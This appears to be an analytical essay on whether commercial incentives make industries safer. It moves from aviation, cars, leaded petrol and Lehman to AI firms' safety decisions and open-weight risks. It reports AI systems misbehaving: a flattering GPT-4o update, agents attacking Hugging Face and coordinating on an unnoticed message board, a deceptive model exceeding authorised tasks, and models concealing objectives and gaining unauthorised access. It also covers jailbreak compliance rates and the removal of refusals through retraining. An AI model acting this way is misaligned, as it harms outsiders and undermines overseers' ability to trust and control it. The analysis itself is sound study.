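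For years the evidence seemed to support Greenspan. Marshall Genzer (2008) recalls in *Alan Greenspan's shocked disbelief* that in late 2005 he called two decades of strong economic performance "clear evidence" for more flexible markets. But markets can perform well for years despite a risk that materializes only once in several decades. There had also been a warning in 1998, when firms' monitoring of one another failed. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and 14 banks and brokers had to rescue it with $3.6 billion. Many of them had dealt with the fund for years without knowing how much it had borrowed from the others.

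It failed again on a much larger scale in 2008. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had about $30 of assets for every dollar of its owners' money, so a fall of little more than 3% in the assets' value could wipe the owners out. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Committee Holds Hearing on the Role of Federal Regulators* (2008) describes how Lehman failed after its investments plummeted in value, and how unregulated derivatives brought the insurer AIG close to bankruptcy. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue, and American unemployment reached 10% the following year. Henry Waxman, the committee's chairman, said that less recklessness on Wall Street or more attentive regulators could have prevented the crisis (Office of Nancy Pelosi, *Oversight Hearing on Causes and Effects of the Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy*).

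On October 23, 2008, Greenspan told Waxman's committee that he had "made a mistake in presuming" that organisations' self-interest would best protect their own shareholders (Bing, 2008, *Mr. Greenspan is shocked! Shocked!*). Washington Examiner's *Greenspan denies blame for crisis, admits ‘flaw’* reports that he called this a flaw in his model of how the world works. The admission went against his own interest, but he still refused to accept blame for the crisis. The Washington Times (2008) pointed out that he found the flaw only after the economy had nearly melted down.

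His claim had been fairly modest, since it required banks to protect only their shareholders, not the public. They failed to protect either, and Lehman's shares fell from about $86 in early 2007 to almost nothing.

One explanation is that the people making the decisions would not bear the losses. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues at Harvard calculated that Lehman's top five executives took out about $1 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and they kept it when the bank failed. But the economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and perhaps did worse. Those chief executives generally hadn't sold their shares before the crash. Many seem to have believed their bets were safe, and better incentives wouldn't have corrected that belief.

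Defenders of free markets reply that banking was never a fair test, because governments insure deposits and lenders expect them to rescue large banks. Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, who testified at the hearing on Lehman, mainly blames government housing policy. The prospect of a rescue does make lenders less watchful, but Lehman's shareholders had no such protection, and Greenspan had expected banks to look after their shareholders' money.

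### What separates the cases

The cases differ in who suffered, how soon anyone could see the harm, and whether people could trace it to a company. Nuclear power and cars each appear twice in this table because profit affected different kinds of harm differently.

| Harm | Who suffered most | When it became visible | Could people trace it to a company? | Who else pressed for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
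| Plane crashes | Passengers and crew | At once | Yes, after an investigation | Regulators, insurers, courts |
| Ordinary faults at nuclear plants | The owner, through lost sales | At once | Yes | A regulator that could close the plant |
| A nuclear disaster | People living nearby | At once, but very rarely | Yes, though it could cost more than the owner must pay | The same regulator |
| Injuries inside cars | Buyers and their passengers | At once, but unsafe designs were hard to spot before crash tests | Yes, once tests and statistics existed | Regulators, insurers, courts |
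| Injuries to pedestrians | Strangers | At once, but the effect of a design showed only in statistics | Rarely to a design | Regulators and raters in Europe, few in the United States |
| Lead from petrol | Everyone, especially children | After decades | No single company's share | Hardly anyone before the 1960s |
| Bank failures | Shareholders, then the public | After years of apparent success | Mostly after the collapse | Regulators who relied on banks' own caution |

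The two industries that appear twice are the most informative, because the companies stay the same while the victim changes. Carmakers that better protected the people inside their cars also sold vehicles that were more dangerous to people outside. This fits Trout's view that markets deal better with harm to customers than with harm to others. It also suggests that a company's good record with its customers is weak evidence about how it will treat everyone else.

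Profit may not make a product safer even when the harm falls on the person who pays. Lehman's shareholders owned the bank and still couldn't see the risks it was taking. Boeing's customers were airlines with expert pilots, who might well have objected to MCAS if Boeing had told them about it. In both cases the loss was large enough to have justified much more care, but it came too late to affect the decisions that caused it. A nuclear plant, by contrast, starts losing money as soon as it shuts down, so its managers quickly learn what their mistakes cost.

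People can also make a hidden harm visible. Car buyers couldn't compare crash protection until outsiders paid for crash tests, and nobody knew how much lead was natural until Patterson measured old ice. Both measurements came from outside the industry, and industry-linked research on passive smoking shows why that matters. Outsiders with a financial interest can still produce useful tests, as insurers did when they funded crash tests because they expected to save money on claims.

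None of these cases shows profit improving safety by itself. The FAA regulated aviation, a strict regulator oversaw the nuclear plants, and crash ratings supplemented compulsory standards. Regulators don't deserve all the credit either, since the FAA approved the MAX and the Federal Reserve shared the banks' confidence. The redesigns that followed the 2012 crash test suggest that market pressure can push companies beyond the legal minimum when somebody publishes a good measurement. It is harder to say how well that pressure would work without a legal minimum, because the industries where profit and safety were most closely aligned were also heavily regulated.

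Jet engines meet nearly all of the favourable conditions. When one fails, passengers are in danger within seconds, investigators recover the parts, and the airline knows who made the engine. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files is similar, since the customer will notice and complain. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed an outsider, and OpenAI hadn't noticed the agents' message board. Pedestrian injuries and leaded petrol are closer precedents for such failures than jet engines are.

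## What AI companies did when safety cost them money

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests against the public good. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks the real test of such a pledge comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Both companies have made several decisions in which safety conflicted with revenue, though outsiders can check some of them much better than others.

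### Two models that OpenAI pulled

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, and one reported that it had praised them for stopping their medication. OpenAI later said it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. Users had liked the new version in trials before the launch. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update.

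OpenAI began restoring the old version three days later, after widespread ridicule. That was an easy decision, because the update had become an embarrassment and the old model was ready to use. The launch is more revealing, because OpenAI put a measure of popularity ahead of its testers' unease. Only OpenAI could have told the public about the testers' doubts, but the admission is fairly credible because it made the company look worse. OpenAI also promised to block future launches of models that behaved badly, even if users liked them.

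In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it said was less prone to flattery. So many people missed the old model that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within about a day. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI made this decision before any customers had used the model and could complain about it, so it is better evidence of restraint than the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update.

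The cost was modest, though. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost only weeks. It also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, especially for a company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. And the evidence came from OpenAI's internal tests, so outsiders can't tell how bad the model was or whether OpenAI would have shelved a slightly better one. In November the company said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases generally, which would cost it more than delaying a single model.

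### The promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more dangerous. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't make its models safe in time. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the general promise to pause alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It still promises to delay dangerous work when it believes it has a significant lead.

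The new policy relies more on regular published reports about risk. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final judgement on whether the safeguards are good enough. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' AI makes much of the danger unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust is a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

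Anthropic's argument is reasonable but incomplete. The old promise required almost nothing of the company in 2023, when no model came close to triggering it, and the company gave it up when keeping it might have become expensive. Anthropic rewrote the promise in public, which is more honest than quietly breaking it, and anyone can verify the change by comparing the two texts. But the change is a reason to put less weight on any Anthropic promise that would take effect only years later.

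Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of Anthropic's recent failings, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces along with Amodei's reply. Calvin also complained that a second, weaker framework contains no binding rules for models Anthropic uses internally, and that the company had sent Congress a draft bill that would override parts of state law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better but defended both policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

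### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the week the new policy took effect, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The company would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

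Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, and potentially much more if other customers left too. Its finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. OpenAI, its main rival, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline and did not share the cost.

Anthropic seems to have been able to bear the eventual cost. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion for July to September, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. The full value of the contract was about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Claude also became the top free app in Apple's US App Store during the dispute, so the refusal may have won customers. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on any of this in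 February.

This is the best-documented case of an AI company accepting a serious cost, because the government stated its demand and punished the refusal in public, and judges examined what happened. However, the case concerns what customers may do with today's models, and Anthropic did not have to slow work on its next model.

### Evaluators now, a slowdown only together

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. Evaluators take up staff time and may reveal secrets, but Anthropic limited both problems when METR studied it. Slowing down could lose the company its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic will accept the evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

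That fits Amodei's "race to the top" theory, that a careful company has more influence when it leads. It also means that Anthropic has committed only to the cheaper part of the plan, and the rest depends on what others do.

Anthropic's spending suggests that it does not expect to hold back while it waits for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reported in September that a draft put the company's future obligations for computing and infrastructure at $518 billion. By November 2 the total was about $895 billion. Calvin had criticised Anthropic's purchases of computing power, and Amodei replied that they were ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. That cannot explain all of the spending, because the later total includes agreements signed after September 30. Amodei could add that a company preparing for an industry-wide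 slowdown still has to compete until one begins. That is probably true, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

### A prospectus as testimony

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus that describes its finances and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares if the prospectus contains a false statement or leaves out something important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The threat of these lawsuits gives the company a reason to be accurate, since the regulator does not vouch for the contents, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states.

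But that threat falls mainly on companies that leave out a risk, so lawyers have reason to list too many. A general warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of danger because a company would probably include it whether or not the danger was real. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) shows that Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public. The risk section for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400, so length alone is little evidence of danger from AI.

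Specific admissions are more informative. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Its models also do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and Anthropic warned that misaligned models could undermine that work. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them.

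These admissions go against Anthropic's interest, and the one about measurement is especially important. If the company is becoming less able to measure alignment, its announcements that each new model is better aligned should carry less weight.

Anthropic was much vaguer about giving up profit for its mission. Investors could learn that it might sacrifice some profit, but not when or how much. It told them that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law gives directors wide discretion over this balance, so they can give up profit but rarely have to. The company said that safety assessments might lead it to delay a model or withhold it from general use. It also said that its success depended largely on having the best frontier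 models, and that their capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations. It has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These are real costs, but donations don't change which models the company trains or releases.

The trust has some power to hold Anthropic to its mission, because it elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes in that election. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the agreement of a committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders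 and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors have even less power. According to Sharma, they can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of more than $2 trillion, so a stake of that size would probably cost well over $100 billion.

### What the lawyers left out

Anthropic's leaders sound more frightened elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", in a post quoted by The State of AI. That month Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would put such a belief in a prospectus. The lawyers wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company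 about catastrophic or existential risks if people developed advanced AI without proper safeguards.

The prospectus mentions the danger but gives no probability and does not say that the chief executive shares the concern. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The wording may also reflect ordinary legal caution, since a number that can't be checked would invite lawsuits. The contrast with Anthropic's earlier talk of extinction helps test the charge that such warnings are only advertising. The State of AI argued that this talk had done Anthropic little harm because it set the company apart from its rivals. When the same talk could lower the price of its shares or expose its directors to lawsuits, Anthropic kept the warning but softened it. That doesn't fit the claim that Anthropic invented the danger, or the claim that it will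 state its fears just as plainly when doing so could hurt the company.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. Securities law mainly requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so the objection applies as much to the law as to Anthropic. The focus on investors still limits what the filing can prove, because it presents a disaster as something that might harm the business, even if most of the victims would have no connection to the company.

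The prospectus is more direct about politics. Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decided, and that customers might put off buying its products or demand extra protection in their contracts. Amodei's essays and his reply to Calvin present such costs as evidence of the company's principles, but to an investor they are just costs, which a future board might want to avoid.

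### Customers, courts, insurers and recruits

Customers pushed the companies both toward and away from safety measures. They objected to flattery in April 2025 and to losing GPT-4o in August. They downloaded Claude when Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon, but were less happy when a safeguard affected their own work. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz mentions Fable's data retention as one possible reason for the slowdown, along with unpopular Opus models and a strong rival from OpenAI. If data retention did contribute, a policy that Anthropic justified on safety grounds cost it sales. Kreps worries that competition from Chinese open models, which will probably answer almost anything, could lead American companies to rethink their safeguards.

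Liability has been slower. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit matters because the victim was an outsider rather than an OpenAI customer. But OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the suit could not have influenced that decision, though fear of lawsuits may have. The attack also did little economic damage, so even a victory for California might not make OpenAI give much weight to the risk of a far worse attack.

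Lawsuits can still be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites. That case was about copyright, and it is a guide to safety lawsuits only where the harm is equally easy to trace.

Insurance seems to have had the least effect. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the figure. Even $300 million would have paid for only a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with the authors. The following month the newspaper reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. Specialist insurers do cover smaller problems, such as losses from a chatbot's mistakes, and may well make the businesses they insure more careful.

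Anthropic's prospectus largely confirms that insurance will not work for the worst risks, warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be able to cover a catastrophic incident. There seems to be no public case of an insurer making a frontier developer delay a model.

Recruitment worked better, at least on a visible issue. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon angered some of its staff and users, and within days the company added language to the agreement against domestic surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned anyway. It is hard to separate the influence of employees from that of customers, but both pushed in the same direction.

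Staff have had less visible influence over how fast the companies build. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with him but stayed at Anthropic. He put the chance of extinction within the decade above 10% and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Someone who thinks Anthropic is the best of several dangerous companies may have good reason to work there, but their disapproval then puts less pressure on the company.

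### Bearable costs

Amodei says that Anthropic's costly choices over the past year far outweigh the items on Calvin's list. Besides the Pentagon dispute, he cites its support for California's AI safety law SB 53, its strict filters on biology, its delay of Mythos, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of these choices. So AI companies do sometimes pay for safety.

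A less flattering reading is that they pay only while the cost is bearable or their rivals share it.

| Decision | Cost of the safer choice | What the company chose | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching the GPT-4o update | Holding back a version that users liked | Launched it, then withdrew it | Users for the flattery, only OpenAI for the testers' doubts |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Some weeks' delay | Shelved it | Mainly OpenAI |
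| Promise to pause alone | Possibly stopping while rivals continued | Dropped the general promise | Anyone who compares the policies |
| Military uses of Claude | A contract and an official blacklisting | Refused | The government and the courts |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and some secrecy | Accepted them | METR, within limits that Anthropic set |
| Slowing down alone | Possibly losing the lead | Declined | Anyone who reads its public statements |

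This reading fits most of the decisions in the table. The companies accepted delays and scrutiny, but Anthropic would not risk its position at the frontier unless its rivals did too. The Pentagon dispute fits least well, because Anthropic didn't know how much it would lose and OpenAI was ready to take its place. But Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that it could survive losing a very large customer. Six decisions by two companies are too few to establish a rule, and neither company has yet had to choose between safety and its own survival.

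That choice may become more likely as the companies spend more. Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic could probably afford one now, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. But its commitments total $895 billion over about two decades. That averages $45 billion a year, or roughly two-thirds of its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Mills notes that some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Losing the Pentagon's business never threatened Anthropic's ability to pay its bills, but a long pause would if revenue stopped growing.

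## When openness helped defenders and when it helped attackers

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but supporters of open release usually point to other technologies that openness has made safer, and they are right about some of these. The examples of ciphers, software flaws and a flu virus show what determines whether openness helps defenders or attackers.

### Breaking ciphers before anyone uses them

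In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured a full description of it. Only the key should have to stay secret, because an army can change a key quickly but not a whole system. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the design will leak, but they don't have to publish it. Still, a cipher that can survive exposure loses little from publication, and its designers gain the help of everyone who tries to break it.

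The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) relied on outside experts to help replace an ageing standard cipher. In 1997 it invited proposals worldwide, and in 1998 it presented 15 candidates for experts to attack. They found weaknesses in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST kept five finalists, and in 2000 it chose the design of two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Their design became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic. Nobody published a practical attack on the full cipher in the following two decades.

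The contest worked partly because the rival teams included some of the world's best codebreakers, and each team had a reason to find faults in the others' designs. It also helped that no bank was using Magenta yet, so its flaws embarrassed Deutsche Telekom but did not harm the public.

Secrecy can delay the discovery of a flaw until it is expensive to fix. The Dutch company NXP kept the cipher in its Mifare Classic chip secret, and the chip went into more than a billion transport and access cards. By 2008 researchers had worked out the cipher by examining the chip and found it weak. NXP went to court to stop a Dutch university from publishing the details, and lost. The only complete fix was to replace the cards.

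AI developers can copy NIST by letting many outsiders test a model before release. NIST's example supports early inspection, but only weakly supports publishing weights. NIST could show people a cipher years before anyone relied on it, but once a model's weights are public, attackers can start using it the same day inspectors start testing it.

### What disclosure does to attacks

Most software is already in use when someone finds a flaw in it. That person can tell only the company that makes the software, which may be slow to act, or tell everyone, including criminals.

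*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that public disclosure of a vulnerability made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that likelihood stays constant over time, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40.

Publicity also attracts attackers. For *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang counted attacks on 14 honeypots, which are bait computers with no legitimate visitors. They tracked 328 flaws in nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, and only 44 of the flaws drew any attacks.

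Attacks seem to rise after a flaw is published, but the size of the rise and the effect of a patch depend on the method. In a comparison of changes over time, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day, and patching a flaw that people already knew about removed 0.48. In a regression that compared each flaw with itself, publishing added only 0.11 attacks a day, and patching also added 0.17. The raw averages show no rise after publication. Secret flaws drew 0.55 attacks per computer per day, published flaws without a patch drew 0.45, and patched flaws drew 0.07. These averages may be misleading because attackers may have preferred some flaws to others.

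A patch can help attackers because it shows them the flaw it fixes. In the same study, the first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, and 40 days after one was published without a patch. Honeypots miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, which may be the most damaging kind.

Together, the two studies suggest a rough break-even point. Suppose a secret flaw draws one attack a day and the company takes 100 days to fix it, for 100 attacks in total. Disclosure shortens the wait to 40 days, so the total falls as long as the daily rate stays below 2.5. By this count, disclosure can be worthwhile even if it doubles the attack rate.

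However, this count stops when the patch appears, and a patch protects only the people who install it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports research finding that in about nine of the 15 months studied, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them. Some organisations can't install patches quickly because their equipment, such as a hospital machine or a factory controller, has to keep running.

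### Many eyes

Heartbleed is the standard counterexample to the programmer Eric Raymond's claim, made in the 1990s, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". It was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free program that websites use to encrypt their traffic, and it let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and keys. The mistake entered the public code at the end of 2011 and reached users in March 2012. Nobody reported it until 2014, when it affected about half a million trusted websites. Anyone could have read the faulty lines, but OpenSSL had roughly one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

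Openness helped more once someone had found the flaw. Engineers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon discovered it independently, and a fix was ready on the day it was announced in April. Most of the largest websites installed the fix within about two days. Researchers led by Zakir Durumeric found no sign of attacks before the announcement, but saw attempts from hundreds of sources afterwards, starting within a day. The code had always been open to inspection, but few people had any reason to inspect it until the flaw became public. Technology companies then began paying for work on OpenSSL and similar projects.

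The xz backdoor of 2024 is harder to classify. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to xz, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed its tired volunteer maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan gained control over releases and hid a backdoor in two of them. The backdoor could have given its owner access to a huge number of servers.

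Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in xz in March 2024, about five weeks after it first appeared and before most stable versions of Linux had adopted it. He found it by accident when he noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long and traced the delay through code he was free to read. Openness let the attacker into the project and later helped Freund find the backdoor, but luck also played a large part. A closed program might hide a similar backdoor for much longer. The public seldom learns about backdoors in closed programs, so nobody can say which kind of software has more of them.

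### A virus without a patch

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In December the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

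People who wanted full publication argued that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that vaccine researchers could use them too. The scientists also had a career interest in publishing, but the benefit to defenders was real. Opponents replied that nobody could protect the public quickly if someone made a virus with those changes. In the 2009 flu pandemic, even rich countries waited about six months for a vaccine, and much of it arrived after the worst wave had passed.

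Flu researchers paused this kind of work in January 2012. Officials considered sharing the details only with people who needed them, but found no practical way to do it. In March, after seeing revised papers and new information, the advisers unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that spring and summer.

No known attack has followed. That is reassuring, but it can't settle the dispute, because the feared disaster was a rare one. The two teams reached similar results at about the same time, so other expert laboratories could probably have done so without their papers. But a group that wants to cause a pandemic may have far less skill than Fouchier or Kawaoka, and a published account could make an attack possible for them.

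### Four questions about a release

These cases suggest four questions. Can defenders fix the problem that openness exposes? How quickly does the fix reach the people at risk? Would attackers have learned the same thing anyway? And can anyone take the release back?

| What became available | Can defenders fix the problem? | How fast does the fix spread? | Would attackers have got it anyway? | Can anyone undo the release? |
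|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate cipher | Yes, by rejecting it | At once, since nobody uses it yet | Probably, once people used it | No, but this hardly matters |
| A flaw in maintained software | Usually | In days on big websites, in years on neglected machines | Often | No, but patched machines are safe |
| The H5N1 details | Not quickly | In months at best | Experts probably, others perhaps not | No |
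| Open weights that help with hacking | Often | As fast as software patches | Depends on the models already available | No |
| Open weights that help with biological weapons | Not quickly | In months or years | Depends on the models already available | No |
| A closed model offered online | Yes, the company can change it | At once | Depends on the models already available | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights |

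Being unable to retract published information does the most damage when the answers to the first two questions are unfavorable. Nobody could retract the details of Heartbleed, but they became less useful to attackers with each server that installed the patch. A published recipe for a virus stays dangerous until vaccines or treatments exist and people receive them.

The table also shows that "openness protects" is too broad a claim, because the same open model could make computer networks safer while leaving the public more exposed to biological attack.

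### How much gpt-oss added

For open weights, the third question is about marginal risk, which is how much danger a release adds beyond what attackers could do without it. The US Commerce Department took this approach in July 2024. It concluded there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government keep watching for such evidence.

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually test how often the released model refuses harmful requests. This test is of little use for judging the risk of open weights, because an attacker can retrain the model. The researchers therefore did what an attacker might do, using OpenAI's own training methods and an assumed budget of millions of dollars.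 They removed nearly all the model's refusals without damaging its general abilities, then trained it to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

In biology, the retrained model improved substantially but still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's internal tests. An outside group, SecureBio, found it about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The harder tests required models to carry out a whole operation on a simulated network, and every model scored zero without hints.

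The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) says OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" danger level in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss.

OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so its conclusion was convenient. But the study tested gpt-oss more severely than its rivals. The researchers retrained only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with the other open models. They also admitted that their attack might not have been the worst possible. The study is far better evidence than a general statement that the model was safe, though it applies only to a model as capable as gpt-oss.

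Measuring only marginal risk can also mislead when many companies do it. Suppose each new open model is 5% better at some dangerous task than the best open model before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after 20 releases the best open model is more than two and a half times as good as at the start. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning without the numbers and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. They thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

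A comparison from September 2025 shows the limits of testing whether models refuse harmful requests. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. That gap matters to people who use DeepSeek's models unmodified, but less to a determined attacker, who can remove the refusals from any open model. The department also promotes American technology, so the result suited its interests.

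### Leaving knowledge out

If developers can't take a model back, they can try to leave the most dangerous knowledge out of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training text. A search flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. In a milder version, they used a second program to keep some of the harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

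The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted an attacker's attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

This is the most encouraging result for open weights, because it makes the inability to recall a released model less important. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, and none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined this with retraining. The models were also small and weak by current standards, and a stronger model might work out some of what its developer filtered out.

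OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only part of the relevant training data does little. It roughly halved some of the biology material used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did no worse in biology than expected from its general ability. Filtering should work better for specialised facts than for hacking, since much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

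### Hackers and defenders so far

Mark Zuckerberg made a new case for openness in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had superhuman hacking ability, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, they would use it to strengthen and update every system. He adds that companies such as Hugging Face relied on open models to repair flaws when dealing with recent incidents.

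The Hugging Face example supports the case for openness, because agents running on a closed company's private models did the damage and open models helped repair it. But the larger argument for openness assumes that people will update every system, and they didn't in the months when attackers outpaced patching. AI may help write patches quickly, but attackers can also use it to study them.

Attackers also use open models. In July 2025 Ukraine's government reported malware that sent requests to Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and linked the malware to Russian military hackers. The malware reached Qwen through an online service, which could have blocked its access. The hackers would have been harder to stop if they had run the model on their own computers.

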